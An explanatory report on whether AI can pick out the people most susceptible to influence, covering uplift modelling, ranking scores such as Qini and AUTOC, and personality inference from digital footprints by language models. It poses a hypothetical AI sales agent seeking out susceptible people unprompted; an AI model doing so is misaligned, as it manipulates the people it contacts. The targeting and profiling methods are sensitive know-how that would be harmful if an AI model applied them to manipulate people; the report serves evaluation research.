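# Measuring whether AI can identify the people most susceptible to influence

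## What is target selection, and how does it differ from persuasive skill?

Target selection is choosing which people to try to influence with a given message. Direct marketers, election campaigns and fraudsters all do it, because each contact takes time or money and most people who receive a given message act as they would have without it. Persuasive skill is the ability to influence people through wording, arguments and the handling of a conversation. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can write persuasive messages, and researchers have tested those messages on many thousands of people. Whether the same models can pick out from a list the people whom a message would influence is a separate question.

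Suppose a charity has written a letter asking for a monthly donation. It has the names of 1,000 people and can afford to post 100 copies. The wording is fixed, so the charity can only choose which 100 people receive the letter.

### Three skills under one word

In everyday use, "targeting" covers at least three things the charity might do with its list. It might infer facts about people, such as guessing from a postcode and purchase history that someone is retired, religious or anxious. This is called trait inference when the facts are personality or other personal characteristics. It might choose whom to approach, which is target selection. Or it might change the message to suit the recipient, such as by writing one letter for pensioners and another for students, which is tailoring. Microtargeting uses data about individuals to decide who gets which message. It can involve all three, though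 most experiments on it test tailoring.

Knowing a lot about a person is not enough to decide whether to send her a letter. A model might correctly infer that a woman on the list is 70 and goes to church every week, yet be unable to predict whether the letter would change what she does with her money.

*Political Campaigns and Big Data* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2014) describes three separate scores that American election campaigns give each voter. A behaviour score is the probability that the person will vote, donate or volunteer. A support score estimates which candidate or position the person prefers. A responsiveness score predicts how the person will react to being contacted. A middling support score doesn't show that a voter is open to persuasion. A score of 50 means only that about half of the people with that score favour the candidate, and any of them may have decided years ago. Nickerson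 ran experiments for Barack Obama's 2012 campaign. He and Rogers call responsiveness difficult to predict in general, and the method they describe for estimating it starts with randomised experiments.

### Susceptibility as a treatment effect

Susceptibility is how much a given attempt at influence changes a given person's belief or action, compared with no attempt. That makes it a treatment effect, the difference between what a person does after an influence attempt and what the same person would have done without it. The statistician Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, writes the effect on a person u as

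Y_t(u) − Y_c(u),

where Y_t(u) is what u does under the treatment and Y_c(u) is what u does under the control condition. For the charity, Y is 1 if the person signs up and 0 if not. The effect of the letter on any one person is therefore 1, 0 or −1.

Nobody can observe this number. The charity either posts the letter to a person or does not, and it sees only the outcome that follows. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Someone who signs up after getting the letter may have been persuaded by it or may have been about to sign up anyway. Radcliffe and Surry (2011) point out in *Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees* that response codes and coupons cannot separate these cases, because a customer who has already decided to buy will use a discount coupon that arrives in time, and the company will count her as a success.

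Testing both conditions in turn on the same subject works in some cases. In Holland's example, someone flicks a light switch, sees the lamp come on, and concludes that the switch caused it. This inference assumes that the response doesn't depend on when the test takes place and that the earlier condition doesn't affect the response to the later one. These assumptions fit people poorly, because someone who has read an appeal remembers it, and a month later she may be richer or fed up with charities.

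The remaining option is to compare groups. A correlation measures how closely two things, such as age and giving, go together across people, whatever the reason. In a randomised trial, researchers send the letter to people chosen at random, so those who get it and those who don't are alike on average in everything else. The difference between the two groups' sign-up rates therefore estimates the letter's effect.

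That difference is an average over everybody, which is no help in choosing 100 names. The charity needs the average among people of a particular kind, and this is the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE: the average treatment effect among people who share the same known characteristics. If x stands for those characteristics (say, over 65 and a past donor), then in a randomised trial

CATE(x) = P(signs up | x, letter) − P(signs up | x, no letter).

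Marketing researchers call the same quantity uplift. Devriendt, Guns and Verbeke (2020), in *Learning to Rank for Uplift Modeling*, describe an uplift score as indicating how susceptible a customer is to the treatment. The company ranks its customers by score and contacts as many from the top as its budget allows. But people with the same recorded traits get the same score, so two past donors over 65 may be ranked equally even if the letter would please one and irritate the other. Only more data about them could separate the two.

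The last term in the formula, P(signs up | x, no letter), is the baseline risk, the chance that a person takes an action when nobody tries to influence them. Much of what is called target selection is really a prediction of baseline risk, and the people with the highest baseline risk can be quite different from those most susceptible to influence.

### Who is worth a letter

When the outcome is yes or no, people fall into only four groups, according to how an influence attempt would affect their outcome. Marketing statisticians have several sets of names for these groups, and the names below follow *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (Kadıoğlu and Michalský, 2024). The numbers for the charity's list are invented.

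| Group | Signs up without the letter? | Signs up with the letter? | People on the list | Effect of one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuadables | No | Yes | 40 | +1 |
| Sure things | Yes | Yes | 150 | 0 |
| Lost causes | No | No | 800 | 0 |
| Do-not-disturbs | Yes | No | 10 | −1 |

If the charity sends no letters, the 160 sure things and do-not-disturbs sign up. A letter to a sure thing or a lost cause wastes a stamp, and a letter to a do-not-disturb loses a donor. Only letters to the 40 persuadables gain donors. The table below gives the expected results of four ways of choosing whom to write to. The middle two assume that the charity can predict perfectly, but that it predicts the wrong quantity.

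| How the charity chooses | Expected sign-ups | Change from posting nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 names at random | 163 | +3 |
| 100 of those who would give without a letter | about 154 | about −6 |
| 100 of those who would give after a letter | about 181 | about +21 |
| The 40 persuadables, leaving 60 letters unsent | 200 | +40 |

Choosing people by baseline risk, which here means their chance of giving without a letter, does worse than sending no letters. About 94 of the letters go to people who would give anyway, and about six go to people who would have given but are put off by the letter. Choosing people who would give after a letter does better, but most of them would also give without one.

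The same list shows how target selection differs from persuasive skill. Suppose a better writer revises the letter so that 40 of the lost causes become persuadable. If the charity writes to 100 people chosen at random, the new letter raises the gain from three donors to seven. With the old letter and an ideal choice of 100 people, the gain is 40. The relative benefit of selection depends on the budget. A charity that could afford to send the old letter to all 1,000 people would gain 30 donors without any selection, and ideal selection would add only ten more by leaving out the do-not-disturbs.

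No real selector comes near those ideal figures, because nobody can see which group a person belongs to. Chickering and Heckerman (2013), in *A Decision Theoretic Approach to Targeted Advertising*, studied a problem much like the charity's, whether Microsoft should mail an advertisement for its MSN internet service to people who had registered Windows 95. They think it very unlikely that an advertiser could ever identify an individual's type, but a trial can estimate two subscription rates for any group of customers. The rate with a mailing is the share of sure things plus the share of persuadables. The rate without one is the share of sure things plus the share of do-not-disturbs. Subtracting the second rate from the first cancels the sure things, so the CATE is the share of persuadables minus the share of do-not-disturbs. On the charity's list that is 4% minus 1%, or three percentage points.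 A trial can recover only this difference, not the two shares behind it, so a group with a CATE of zero may consist of people the letter does not affect, or include equal numbers whom it wins and loses.

After estimating how an offer changes people's behaviour, a marketer still has to subtract its costs. In one of Chickering and Heckerman's worked examples, 40% of a group subscribe if they get the offer and 20% if they do not. The normal price is 10, the offer price is 8 and a mailing costs 0.5, so the expected gain per letter is 8 × 0.4 − 10 × 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. With the same response rates at full price, the gain would be 1.5. The discount therefore uses up more than half of the benefit, and part of it goes to people who would have paid full price. Chickering and Heckerman then tested the approach on about 110,000 customer records from an experiment in which roughly nine in ten people had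 received the advertisement. Radcliffe and Surry put the gain over mailing everyone at between 5 and 20 cents per person.

Radcliffe and Surry also collect cases in which companies picked the wrong people. US Bank had a response model, which predicts who will buy after a mailing. Mailing the 30% of customers it ranked highest produced almost no extra sales, because those customers would have bought anyway. An uplift model picked a different 30%, who accounted for 90% of the extra sales that a mailing to everyone had produced. At a mobile phone company, a campaign to stop customers leaving raised departures from 9% to 10%. Limiting it to a well-chosen 30% of customers brought departures below 8%. Radcliffe and Surry helped to develop commercial software for this kind of modelling and had good reason to pick striking cases, so the figures are weak evidence of the typical gain. The cases do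 show that companies make this mistake and that it can make a campaign counterproductive.

The mistake is easy to make because baseline behaviour is much easier to see than change. Radcliffe and Surry regard a purchase rate of 1% without contact and 1.1% with it as fairly typical. At those rates, about ten of every eleven buyers in the contacted group would have bought anyway, and a statistical model that looks for what buyers have in common will mostly describe those ten. They built an artificial dataset of 64,000 records in which one variable largely determined how much people spent and another determined how much the treatment changed their spending. They fitted one model to the treated people and another to the untreated, then subtracted one set of predictions from the other. The result used only the first variable. An AI system that has learned a lot about who gives to charity could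 fail in a similar way, by naming generous people instead of those whose giving an appeal would change.

### Susceptible to what?

Which of the four groups a person belongs to depends on the particular attempt to influence them. Someone who is a lost cause for the charity's letter might be a persuadable for a phone call from a friend, and a person open to an investment pitch may be unmoved by a political one. Holland's notation reflects this by defining each response for a specific person and treatment.

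Fraud offers some evidence that different attempts succeed with different people. A telephone survey for AARP, the American organisation for older people, found that victims of investment fraud were more likely than the general population to be male, married, college-educated and earning $50,000 or more. Victims of lottery fraud were more likely to be single, less educated and on lower incomes. These correlations mix susceptibility with exposure, since investment fraudsters may call richer people more often. *Financial Fraud Among Older Americans* similarly concludes that no single factor uniquely predicts who falls victim across types of fraud, or even across kinds of investment fraud. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) also found that the effects of AI systems differed between public policy, finance and health. A test of target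 selection therefore has to specify the attempt, and a good score on one attempt is weak evidence about another.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Researchers who evaluate AI systems distinguish capability from propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li et al., 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. For target selection, the capability question is how well a model chooses when it is given the charity's list and asked for the 100 people whom the letter would change most. The propensity question is whether a model with its own goal to meet, such as an AI sales agent with a quota and a free choice of whom to call, starts seeking out susceptible people without being told to.

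In marketing, a "propensity model" predicts how likely someone is to buy. *Iterative Causal Segmentation* (2024) defines the propensity score as the probability of a purchase with no intervention, which is the same as baseline risk. From here on, this report uses "propensity" differently, to mean a tendency of an AI system.

Research has so far focused mostly on what AI systems can do (capabilities) rather than what they tend to do (propensities). According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), propensities have lacked a formal model like the one that compares a system's ability with a task's difficulty, and most existing indicators only count how often a bias or tendency appears. Romero and colleagues have since released test material for 28 propensities, including risk aversion and Machiavellianism, but none of them is a tendency to seek out susceptible people. The closest available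 comparison suggests that a capability score can't fill this gap. Akbulut and colleagues measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour, and found that how often the model used the tactics did not consistently predict how much people changed.

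## How can one tell whether a ranking of people by susceptibility is right?

Counting how many of the top-ranked people do what a message asks favors the wrong rankings, because the count includes people who would have done it anyway. Suppose two analysts each pick 100 people from the charity's list to receive a letter. The first picks 100 sure things, who would give anyway, and all 100 sign up. The second picks the 40 persuadables and 60 lost causes, and 40 people sign up. The first analyst looks better, although her letters gained no donors and the second analyst's gained 40.

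The count doesn't show what the same people would have done without a letter. A randomised trial can show this for groups. Each analyst ranks everyone using only information from before the letters went out. Then, among the people at the top of each ranking, the charity compares those who got a letter with those who did not. The expected rates are 100% with or without the letter for the first analyst's 100 names, and 40% with it and zero without it for the second analyst's.

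Because chance alone decides who gets a letter, one trial can test any number of rankings, including rankings that somebody thinks of years later. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, describe a simple way to do the sums. Let W be 1 if a person got the letter and 0 if not, let Y be 1 if the person signed up, and let π be the chance of getting a letter. Each person then receives the score

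Γ = WY/π − (1 − W)Y/(1 − π).

If half the people get letters, someone who signs up after a letter scores +2, someone who signs up without one scores −2, and everyone else scores 0. The average score in any group estimates the letter's effect on that group, as long as nobody used the trial's outcomes to form the group.

The comparison is less trustworthy when people choose whether to take part. In *Who Benefits from Telemonitoring?*, Kou (2026) studied a Singapore programme that gives people with high blood pressure a monitor to use at home. Participation was not randomised, so Kou paired each participant with a similar patient outside the programme and ranked patients by predicted benefit. In the top tenth of the ranking, participants were 19 percentage points more likely than their matches to have their blood pressure under control after six months, compared with five points across all patients.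 But in the data used to build the model, participants and non-participants in the top tenth differed in how long ago they had been diagnosed and how many drugs they took. Kou could not rule out that such differences explain part of the 19 points.

### Reminding students to apply for aid

American students who receive federal financial aid must renew their application, the FAFSA, every year. In 2017 and 2018 the City University of New York and ideas42, a behavioural science organisation, tested reminders in randomised trials on over 53,000 community college students who had not yet renewed. The treated students got texts and emails that linked to the form, told them where to find help or warned that they could lose money, while the control group got only the college's usual emails. The reminders raised the share of students who filed by the priority deadline by 6.4 percentage points in 2017,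 from 37% to 43%, and by 12.1 points in 2018, from 38% to 50%.

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2024) used these trials to study which students the university should remind if it could not remind everyone. It focused on 2017, when half of the students were in the control group. Reminding a random half of the students would, on average, produce half the benefit of reminding everyone, so a useful ranking has to do better.

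Reminding the students least likely to file can be a poor strategy, even though they seem to need reminders most and have the most room to improve. Athey and colleagues trained a model on the control group to predict who would file without reminders. They estimated that reminding only the less likely half would raise the overall filing rate from 36.5% to about 38.5%, less than a third of the gain from reminding everyone. The more likely half must therefore account for more than two-thirds of that gain. Reminding a randomly chosen half would have worked better than reminding the less likely half, since it would achieve about half the gain on average.

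The researchers also ranked students by estimated treatment effect, with a causal forest. This method builds thousands of decision trees, each of which splits students into groups whose responses to the reminders differ as much as possible. A student's estimated effect is the difference in filing rates between students who did and did not get reminders, among those who often land in the same groups as her. Reminding the top half of this ranking would have raised the filing rate to 41.2%.

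A much simpler model did better still. It takes the predicted chance that a student would file without reminders and assumes that reminders shift everyone's log-odds of filing by the same amount:

log-odds of filing = α(x) + βt,

where α(x) is the starting point of a student with characteristics x, t is 1 for students who get reminders and 0 for the rest, and β is the shift. An equal shift in log-odds is an unequal shift in probability. With an illustrative β of 0.25, a student with a 50% chance of filing rises to about 56%, while a student with a 5% chance rises only to about 6%. A student with a 95% chance also gains only about one point. The model therefore puts students with middling chances first, and in this trial it put those with low chances last.

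| Which half of the students gets reminders | Share of the full benefit (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Those least likely to file | Under a third |
| A random half | 50% |
| Those with the largest effects according to the causal forest | 68% (60–77%) |
| Those with the largest effects according to the simple model | About 75% (67–84%) |

The simple model did better because a student's baseline chance of filing is fairly easy to predict and her response to a reminder is not. Athey and colleagues think the reminders worked best on students who were already close to filing and needed a small push. Reminding the students most likely to file would have worked well, but reminding the least likely seemed at least as sensible beforehand, and only the trial could show which was right. The practical gain from targeting was small in this case because reminders cost little and the researchers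 found no sign that they discouraged anyone.

### Customers who are about to leave

Companies that want to keep their customers often predict who is most likely to cancel and send those people an offer. Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, used two field experiments to test whether these are the right customers to approach. According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for “Retention Futility”*, in one experiment a North American membership organisation added a gift to some of its renewal letters. In the other, a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up. Ascarza estimated how much each kind of customer responded, then compared a campaign aimed at the customers most likely to leave with the same type of campaign aimed at those most sensitive to the offer.

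Choosing customers by sensitivity reduced the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points more than choosing them by risk. In some cases, approaching the customers at highest risk increased departures. *Ascarza’s “Retention Futility”* (Grewal, 2019) explains that these comparisons are simulations on the trial data, so they estimate what each campaign would have achieved among these customers.

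Iyengar and Schleicher (2016), in *The perils of proactive churn prevention using plan recommendations*, describe a field experiment in which a campaign to retain customers led more of them to leave. They found evidence that the campaign weakened customers' habit of staying on the same plan and drew likely leavers' attention to their past usage. *Segment Discovery* (2024) reports a similar pattern at another company. Customers whom the company expected to stay hardly reacted to its message, and those with lower predicted retention tended to react badly. Contacting only the 6.5% of customers with the best predicted response gave a retention rate 2.35% higher, in relative terms, than the company's old policy of selecting by predicted retention.

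Baseline risk can be a reasonable guide to who will benefit most. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, compared targeting by baseline risk with targeting by estimated treatment effect in five randomised trials, covering grants to very poor families in India, job training, small school classes, acupuncture for headaches and liquorice for sore throats after surgery. In most of the trials, the people who were worst off at the start benefited more on average, though baseline risk left much of the variation unexplained. Sharma and Wilder then simulated a very accurate model of treatment effects by letting it see part of the outcomes in advance. Targeting by this model's estimates did much better than targeting by risk, and usually still did better when they deliberately biased the data. But most of the trials had collected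 too little information to predict individual differences in effect well. Depending on the case, ranking people by a poor estimate of treatment effect may therefore work less well than ranking them by a good estimate of baseline risk.

### One score for a whole ranking

Comparing treated and untreated people in the top half gives a different answer from comparing them in the top tenth. Yadlowsky and colleagues define a curve that covers every cut-off, the targeting operator characteristic, or TOC. For any fraction u of the population,

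TOC(u) = average effect in the top fraction u of the ranking − average effect in the whole population.

Suppose a university sorts its students into five equal groups, ranked from most to least responsive, and a trial shows that reminders raise filing by 9, 6, 5, 3 and 2 percentage points in the five groups. The average effect is 5 points. The effect in the top fifth is 9, which is 4 points above the average, so TOC(0.2) is 4. The top two groups average 7.5, so TOC(0.4) is 2.5. When u is 1, the top group includes everyone, so TOC is zero.

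There are two common ways to turn the curve into a single number. AUTOC is the area under the TOC curve, and the Qini coefficient is the area under the curve after multiplying each point by u:

AUTOC = ∫₀¹ TOC(u) du

Qini = ∫₀¹ u · TOC(u) du.

The product u · TOC(u) is the number of extra applications from reminding the top-ranked fraction u of students instead of a random group of the same size, as a share of all students. At u = 0.4, it is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 percentage point, so with 1,000 students, reminding the top 400 produces ten more applications than reminding a random 400.

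| Group, in ranked order | Effect (points) | u at the end of the group | TOC(u) | u · TOC(u) | Average weight in Qini | Average weight in AUTOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.2 | 4.00 | 0.8 | +0.4 | +1.61 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.4 | 2.50 | 1.0 | +0.2 | +0.22 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.6 | 1.67 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.64 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.89 |

If the effect is the same for everyone within a group, the graph of u · TOC(u) starts at zero and follows straight lines between the values in the table. The Qini coefficient is the area under those lines, 0.2 × (0.8 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.6) = 0.68.

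AUTOC takes a little more work to calculate because the TOC curve bends. The curve stays at 4 throughout the first group, which contributes an area of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. In the second group, the accumulated effect is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 from the first group plus 6(u − 0.2) from the second, so TOC(u) = (1.8 + 6(u − 0.2))/u − 5. The area under this part is 0.616. The same calculation for the last three groups gives 0.405, 0.233 and 0.069, for a total of about 2.12.

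The last two columns show which parts of the ranking count most toward each score. Both scores are weighted averages of the treatment effects, with positive weights near the top of the ranking and negative weights near the bottom. For a person at position t, where 0 is the top and 1 is the bottom, the Qini weight is ½ − t and the AUTOC weight is −ln(t) − 1. The Qini coefficient treats the two ends of the ranking symmetrically, so failing to put unresponsive people last lowers it as much as failing to put responsive people first. AUTOC depends much more on the first few people. Mistakenly swapping the university's top two groups would lower the Qini coefficient by 18%, to 0.56, and AUTOC by 39%, to about 1.29.

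A random ranking scores zero on both Qini and AUTOC. Any top slice of it is a fair sample of the population, with an average effect of 5, so TOC(u) is zero everywhere. A ranking in exactly the wrong order scores −0.68 on Qini and about −1.90 on AUTOC. A ranking that puts sure things first can also score below zero, even if everyone at the top files, because their effects are smaller than average.

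A ranking can also score zero because everyone is equally susceptible. If reminders raised everyone's chance of filing by exactly 5 percentage points, even a perfect analyst would score zero. The maximum score depends on how much people differ in susceptibility, so an AUTOC of 2 could be excellent in one population and mediocre in another. Two rankings are directly comparable only when they cover the same people and the same attempt at influence.

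The choice of score can decide whether one method appears to beat another. Yadlowsky and colleagues used data from the advertising company Criteo to compare two rankings of internet users. One ranked users by their chance of visiting a website without seeing an advertisement, and the other by the estimated effect of the advertisement. They trained the models on 320,000 people and tested them on another 320,000. The effect-based ranking had an AUTOC about 25% higher, but the two Qini coefficients were almost identical. The effect-based ranking was much better at finding a small group of highly responsive users, but this advantage disappeared once the group included more than about 10% of users. AUTOC is therefore the more useful score for an advertiser who can afford to reach only a few people, while one who plans to reach half of them would gain little from the effect-based ranking.

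In simulations, Yadlowsky and colleagues found that AUTOC was better at detecting a good ranking when only a tenth of people responded, and that Qini was better when responses varied across most of the population. *UpliftBench* (2026) found a problem with Qini on one standard benchmark where outcomes are amounts, such as money donated, instead of yes or no. A model's Qini score there was effectively unrelated to how accurately the model estimated effects, though other ranking scores remained informative. Qini did track accuracy on two other families of data, so the problem does not affect every outcome of this kind, but it would still be sensible to report more than one score.

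### Noisy estimates and fresh data

Even a large trial contains little information about any one person. In the student-aid trial, about 43% of reminded students and 37% of the others filed. Suppose a group of 100 students had similar recorded characteristics and half of them got reminders. At those filing rates, the group's estimated effect would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, larger than the average effect of 6.4. By chance alone, many such groups will appear to respond twice as strongly as average, and many others will appear less likely to file when reminded.

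A flexible model fits this luck along with any real pattern. Suppose the treated part-time students at one college filed more often than the untreated ones for reasons unrelated to the reminders. The model will rank part-time students at that college near the top. If the analyst then checks the ranking against the same students, she will find the same difference and conclude that the model was right, even though the difference would vanish with new students.

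The analyst has to test the ranking on people whose outcomes she did not use to build it. Athey and colleagues randomly divided their students into ten parts, or folds. They fitted a model on nine folds, used it to rank the students in the tenth, and compared the treated and untreated students there. They repeated this until every fold had served as the test set, a procedure called cross-fitting. It lets every student contribute to both fitting the model and testing the ranking, without any student's outcome influencing their own rank.

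In the fresh data, the differences in effect that the causal forest predicted were real but exaggerated. When the researchers compared predicted with actual differences, they got slopes between 0.55 and 0.79, where 1 would have meant accurate predictions and zero pure noise. This exaggeration doesn't affect AUTOC or Qini, which use only the order of the ranking, but the order was imperfect too. In one version of the 2017 analysis, the quarter of students with the highest predicted effects responded slightly less than the quarter below them, although the difference was well within the margin of error. A test based on AUTOC gave clear evidence of a useful ranking in 2017. In 2018, when far fewer students were in the control group, the evidence was clear only after the researchers added information from later in the semester, including which students had dropped out. Those students responded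 less to the reminders.

In cross-fitting, the models for different folds share most of their training data, so their errors are related, and an analyst who treats the folds as separate experiments will be overconfident. Wager (2024), in *Sequential Validation of Treatment Heterogeneity*, simulated trials of 1,000 people in which everyone had the same treatment effect. When he pooled five folds as if they were separate experiments, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time did so in 9.7% of trials. He recommends going through the folds in order, so that the model for each fold learns only from earlier ones. This reduced the false alarm rate to 5.2%. When real differences existed, it detected them in 66% of trials, compared with 21% for a more cautious method that takes the median result across the folds. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests*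 (2026) also finds that when everyone has the same effect, the test statistic does not follow the bell curve with which analysts normally compare it.

A ranking from outside the trial avoids these problems, because the whole trial can serve as fresh data. The ranking could come from an established medical risk score, or from a language model that had never seen the trial's results. Yadlowsky and colleagues tested outside rankings on two large trials of intensive blood pressure treatment, with 9,069 and 4,535 patients. They used two published risk scores and three models, each trained on one trial and tested on the other. None of the five rankings did significantly better than chance in either trial. Patients may have benefited about equally, the characteristics that affected benefit may not have been recorded, or the trials may have been too small to detect a difference. Other researchers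 had reported finding patients in these trials who benefited more. After writing to them, Yadlowsky and colleagues identified problems of method or reporting that would tend to invalidate some of those findings.

To get around the noise, researchers often take the characteristics of real people and generate their outcomes by computer, both with and without treatment, so that they know every individual effect exactly. *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (Panagopoulos, 2026) compared 19 methods on 112 such datasets and five real ones. The methods that ranked people best in the artificial data were not reliably the best in the real data, even by the same score. Accuracy on individual effects was a poor guide to choosing a method even within the artificial data, where the most accurate method came only about twelfth on average by Qini coefficient.

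## How well can personality be read from digital footprints?

A digital footprint is the record a person leaves online, such as likes, posts, purchases and chats. Since the early 2010s, psychologists and computer scientists have tested how much of someone's personality a computer can infer from it. Most use the Big Five, the standard set of personality traits: openness to new experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset). Volunteers fill in a questionnaire, and the researchers predict each volunteer's score from the footprint alone, then calculate the correlation, r, between the predicted and questionnaire scores. An r of 0 means the predictions are useless for ranking people, and an r of 1 means they match the questionnaire perfectly. In most studies r is about 0.3.

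### From Facebook Likes to trait scores

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used Facebook Likes, which people click to show approval of a band, book, product or website. Likes therefore reflect what people read, watch and listen to more than what they write. The data came from 58,466 American volunteers who had used myPersonality, a Facebook application offering personality tests.

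The researchers began with a table that had a row for every user and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. A cell held a 1 if the user had clicked that Like and a 0 if not, and only about 0.3% of the cells held a 1. They then shrank the table with singular-value decomposition, a technique that finds columns which tend to go together. If people who like John Coltrane also tend to like TED talks and *The Daily Show*, one new column can hold much of the information in those three. This left each user with 100 numbers, C₁ to C₁₀₀. Finally, the researchers used linear regression to find the weights that best turned those numbers into questionnaire scores:

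openness = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀.

They divided the users into ten folds, as in the student-aid study, so nobody's own questionnaire answers influenced the prediction for that person.

The predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with openness scores, 0.40 with extraversion and 0.30 or less with the other three traits. Facts such as age, sex and political party were easier to predict. The correlation for age was 0.75, and the model could distinguish a man from a woman in 93% of random pairs and a Democrat from a Republican in 85%. These percentages are easy to misread as the accuracy of picking people out of the whole sample. The model could distinguish a gay man from a straight man in 88% of pairs, but only 4.3% of the men in the sample were classified as gay, so a list of the men with the highest scores would still include many straight men.

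Some of the most informative Likes had no obvious link to what they predicted. Liking curly fries was among the best predictors of a high intelligence score. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay group, so the model had to rely on more popular and less revealing Likes, such as Britney Spears. Likes may therefore reveal things that people don't state openly.

Two years later, Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared predictions from Likes with the judgements of people who knew the volunteers. The University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection* describes the study. The 86,220 volunteers had completed a 100-item questionnaire, and friends or relatives described some of them on a ten-item version. One person judged each of 17,622 volunteers, and two people judged each of 14,410. With ten Likes, the computer's predictions were closer to the volunteers' own answers than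 a work colleague's judgements. It took 70 Likes to beat a friend or flatmate, 150 to beat a parent or sibling and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user had about 227. Overall, the correlation with the volunteers' own answers was 0.56 for the computer and 0.49 for the human judges.

The comparison favoured the computer in one respect, because it was asked to predict how people describe themselves and had been trained on thousands of other people's self-descriptions. A spouse has had no such training, and may have good reasons to disagree with their partner's self-description.

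In later reviews, people judged personality more accurately than computers did. *Digital data and personality* (2024) pooled 534 results from 42 studies of computer prediction and found an average correlation of 0.30. For human judges, it pooled ratings of 24,124 people and found averages from 0.38 for neuroticism to 0.57 for openness. Two earlier reviews of computer prediction were slightly more favourable. *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Azucar, Marengo and Settanni, 2018) found averages from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion, and better results when studies combined several kinds of data or added demographics. *Predicting Big Five personality traits from smartphone data* (Marengo, 2023) reports an average of about 0.34 for Facebook data alone, and its own review found small to moderate correlations for phone records. The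 2015 study's correlation of 0.56 is well above what researchers usually get.

### What a correlation of 0.3 buys

Suppose the charity with 1,000 names wants to send its 100 letters to the most agreeable people on the list. It ranks everyone by predicted agreeableness and picks the top 100. This leaves open whether agreeable people respond more to the letter.

If scores follow a bell curve, the people in the top tenth of a ranking average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on the score used to rank them. (About two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the mean.) If that score is a prediction that has a correlation of r with the real trait, the group's expected distance above the mean on the real trait is r times as large. With r = 0.3, that is 0.3 × 1.75, or about 0.53 standard deviations. If the trait is agreeableness, the average person chosen is then more agreeable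 than about 70% of the population.

| Correlation between prediction and trait | Average of the 100 chosen, in standard deviations above the mean | How many are really among the 100 most agreeable | How many are less agreeable than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 22 | 29 |
| 0.45 | 0.79 | 29 | 19 |
| 1 (perfect prediction) | 1.75 | 100 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the charity finds about twice as many very agreeable people as it would by chance, but it misses 78 of the 100 most agreeable, and 29 of its letters go to people who are less agreeable than average. An advertiser with millions of names might benefit from this accuracy, but it is too low to show much about what one particular person is like.

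### Reading people without training data

The method used on Likes needs thousands of people whose footprints and questionnaire scores are both available. The resulting model also works only on the kind of data it was built from, so one built on Likes can't be used on emails. A language model can rate the author of almost any text without seeing examples first, which researchers call zero-shot inference.

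Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could infer personality from the status updates of 1,000 myPersonality users, each of whom had written at least 200. They gave the models the updates in batches of 20, asked for a rating from 1 to 5 on each trait, and averaged the ratings. The average correlation with a 100-item questionnaire was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4, and correlations for individual traits ranged from 0.22 to 0.33. An earlier model, which other researchers had trained on Facebook posts to predict personality, averaged 0.37. The general-purpose models came fairly close to that with a short prompt and no training sample, so anyone with a chatbot and some of a person's writing can do this kind of profiling.

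Much of the accuracy came from the first 20 updates, and most correlations were near their maximum well before 200. The gender differences in the models' ratings also didn't match those in the questionnaire scores. On the questionnaire, women scored higher than men on agreeableness and neuroticism. Both models rated women higher on every trait except neuroticism, where there was no significant difference. Anyone who used those ratings to select conscientious people would choose too many women, although correcting for gender made no significant difference to the overall correlations.

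A long, personal conversation might reveal more about personality than Facebook posts, which are public performances. *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used interviews with 555 American adults about recent emotional and social experiences, with transcripts averaging nearly 3,000 words. In the same session, participants completed the BFI-10, a questionnaire with only two questions per trait, and 518 had usable scores. Four models, including GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, then rated their personalities from the transcripts.

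The results were worse than for Facebook posts. The best correlation for any trait was 0.25, for GPT-4.1 Mini on conscientiousness. A Llama model from Meta had slightly negative correlations for extraversion and neuroticism. Telling the models to reason step by step did not reliably help. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that correlations were highest when the models read about the first 1,000 words of the transcript rather than all of it.

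Randomness in the models' answers can't explain these results. When Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 Mini three times on the same transcripts, its trait scores barely changed. Different models' scores also matched one another far more closely than any model's scores matched the participants' self-ratings. The models seem to have rated each speaker in much the same way, with little relation to how the speakers saw themselves.

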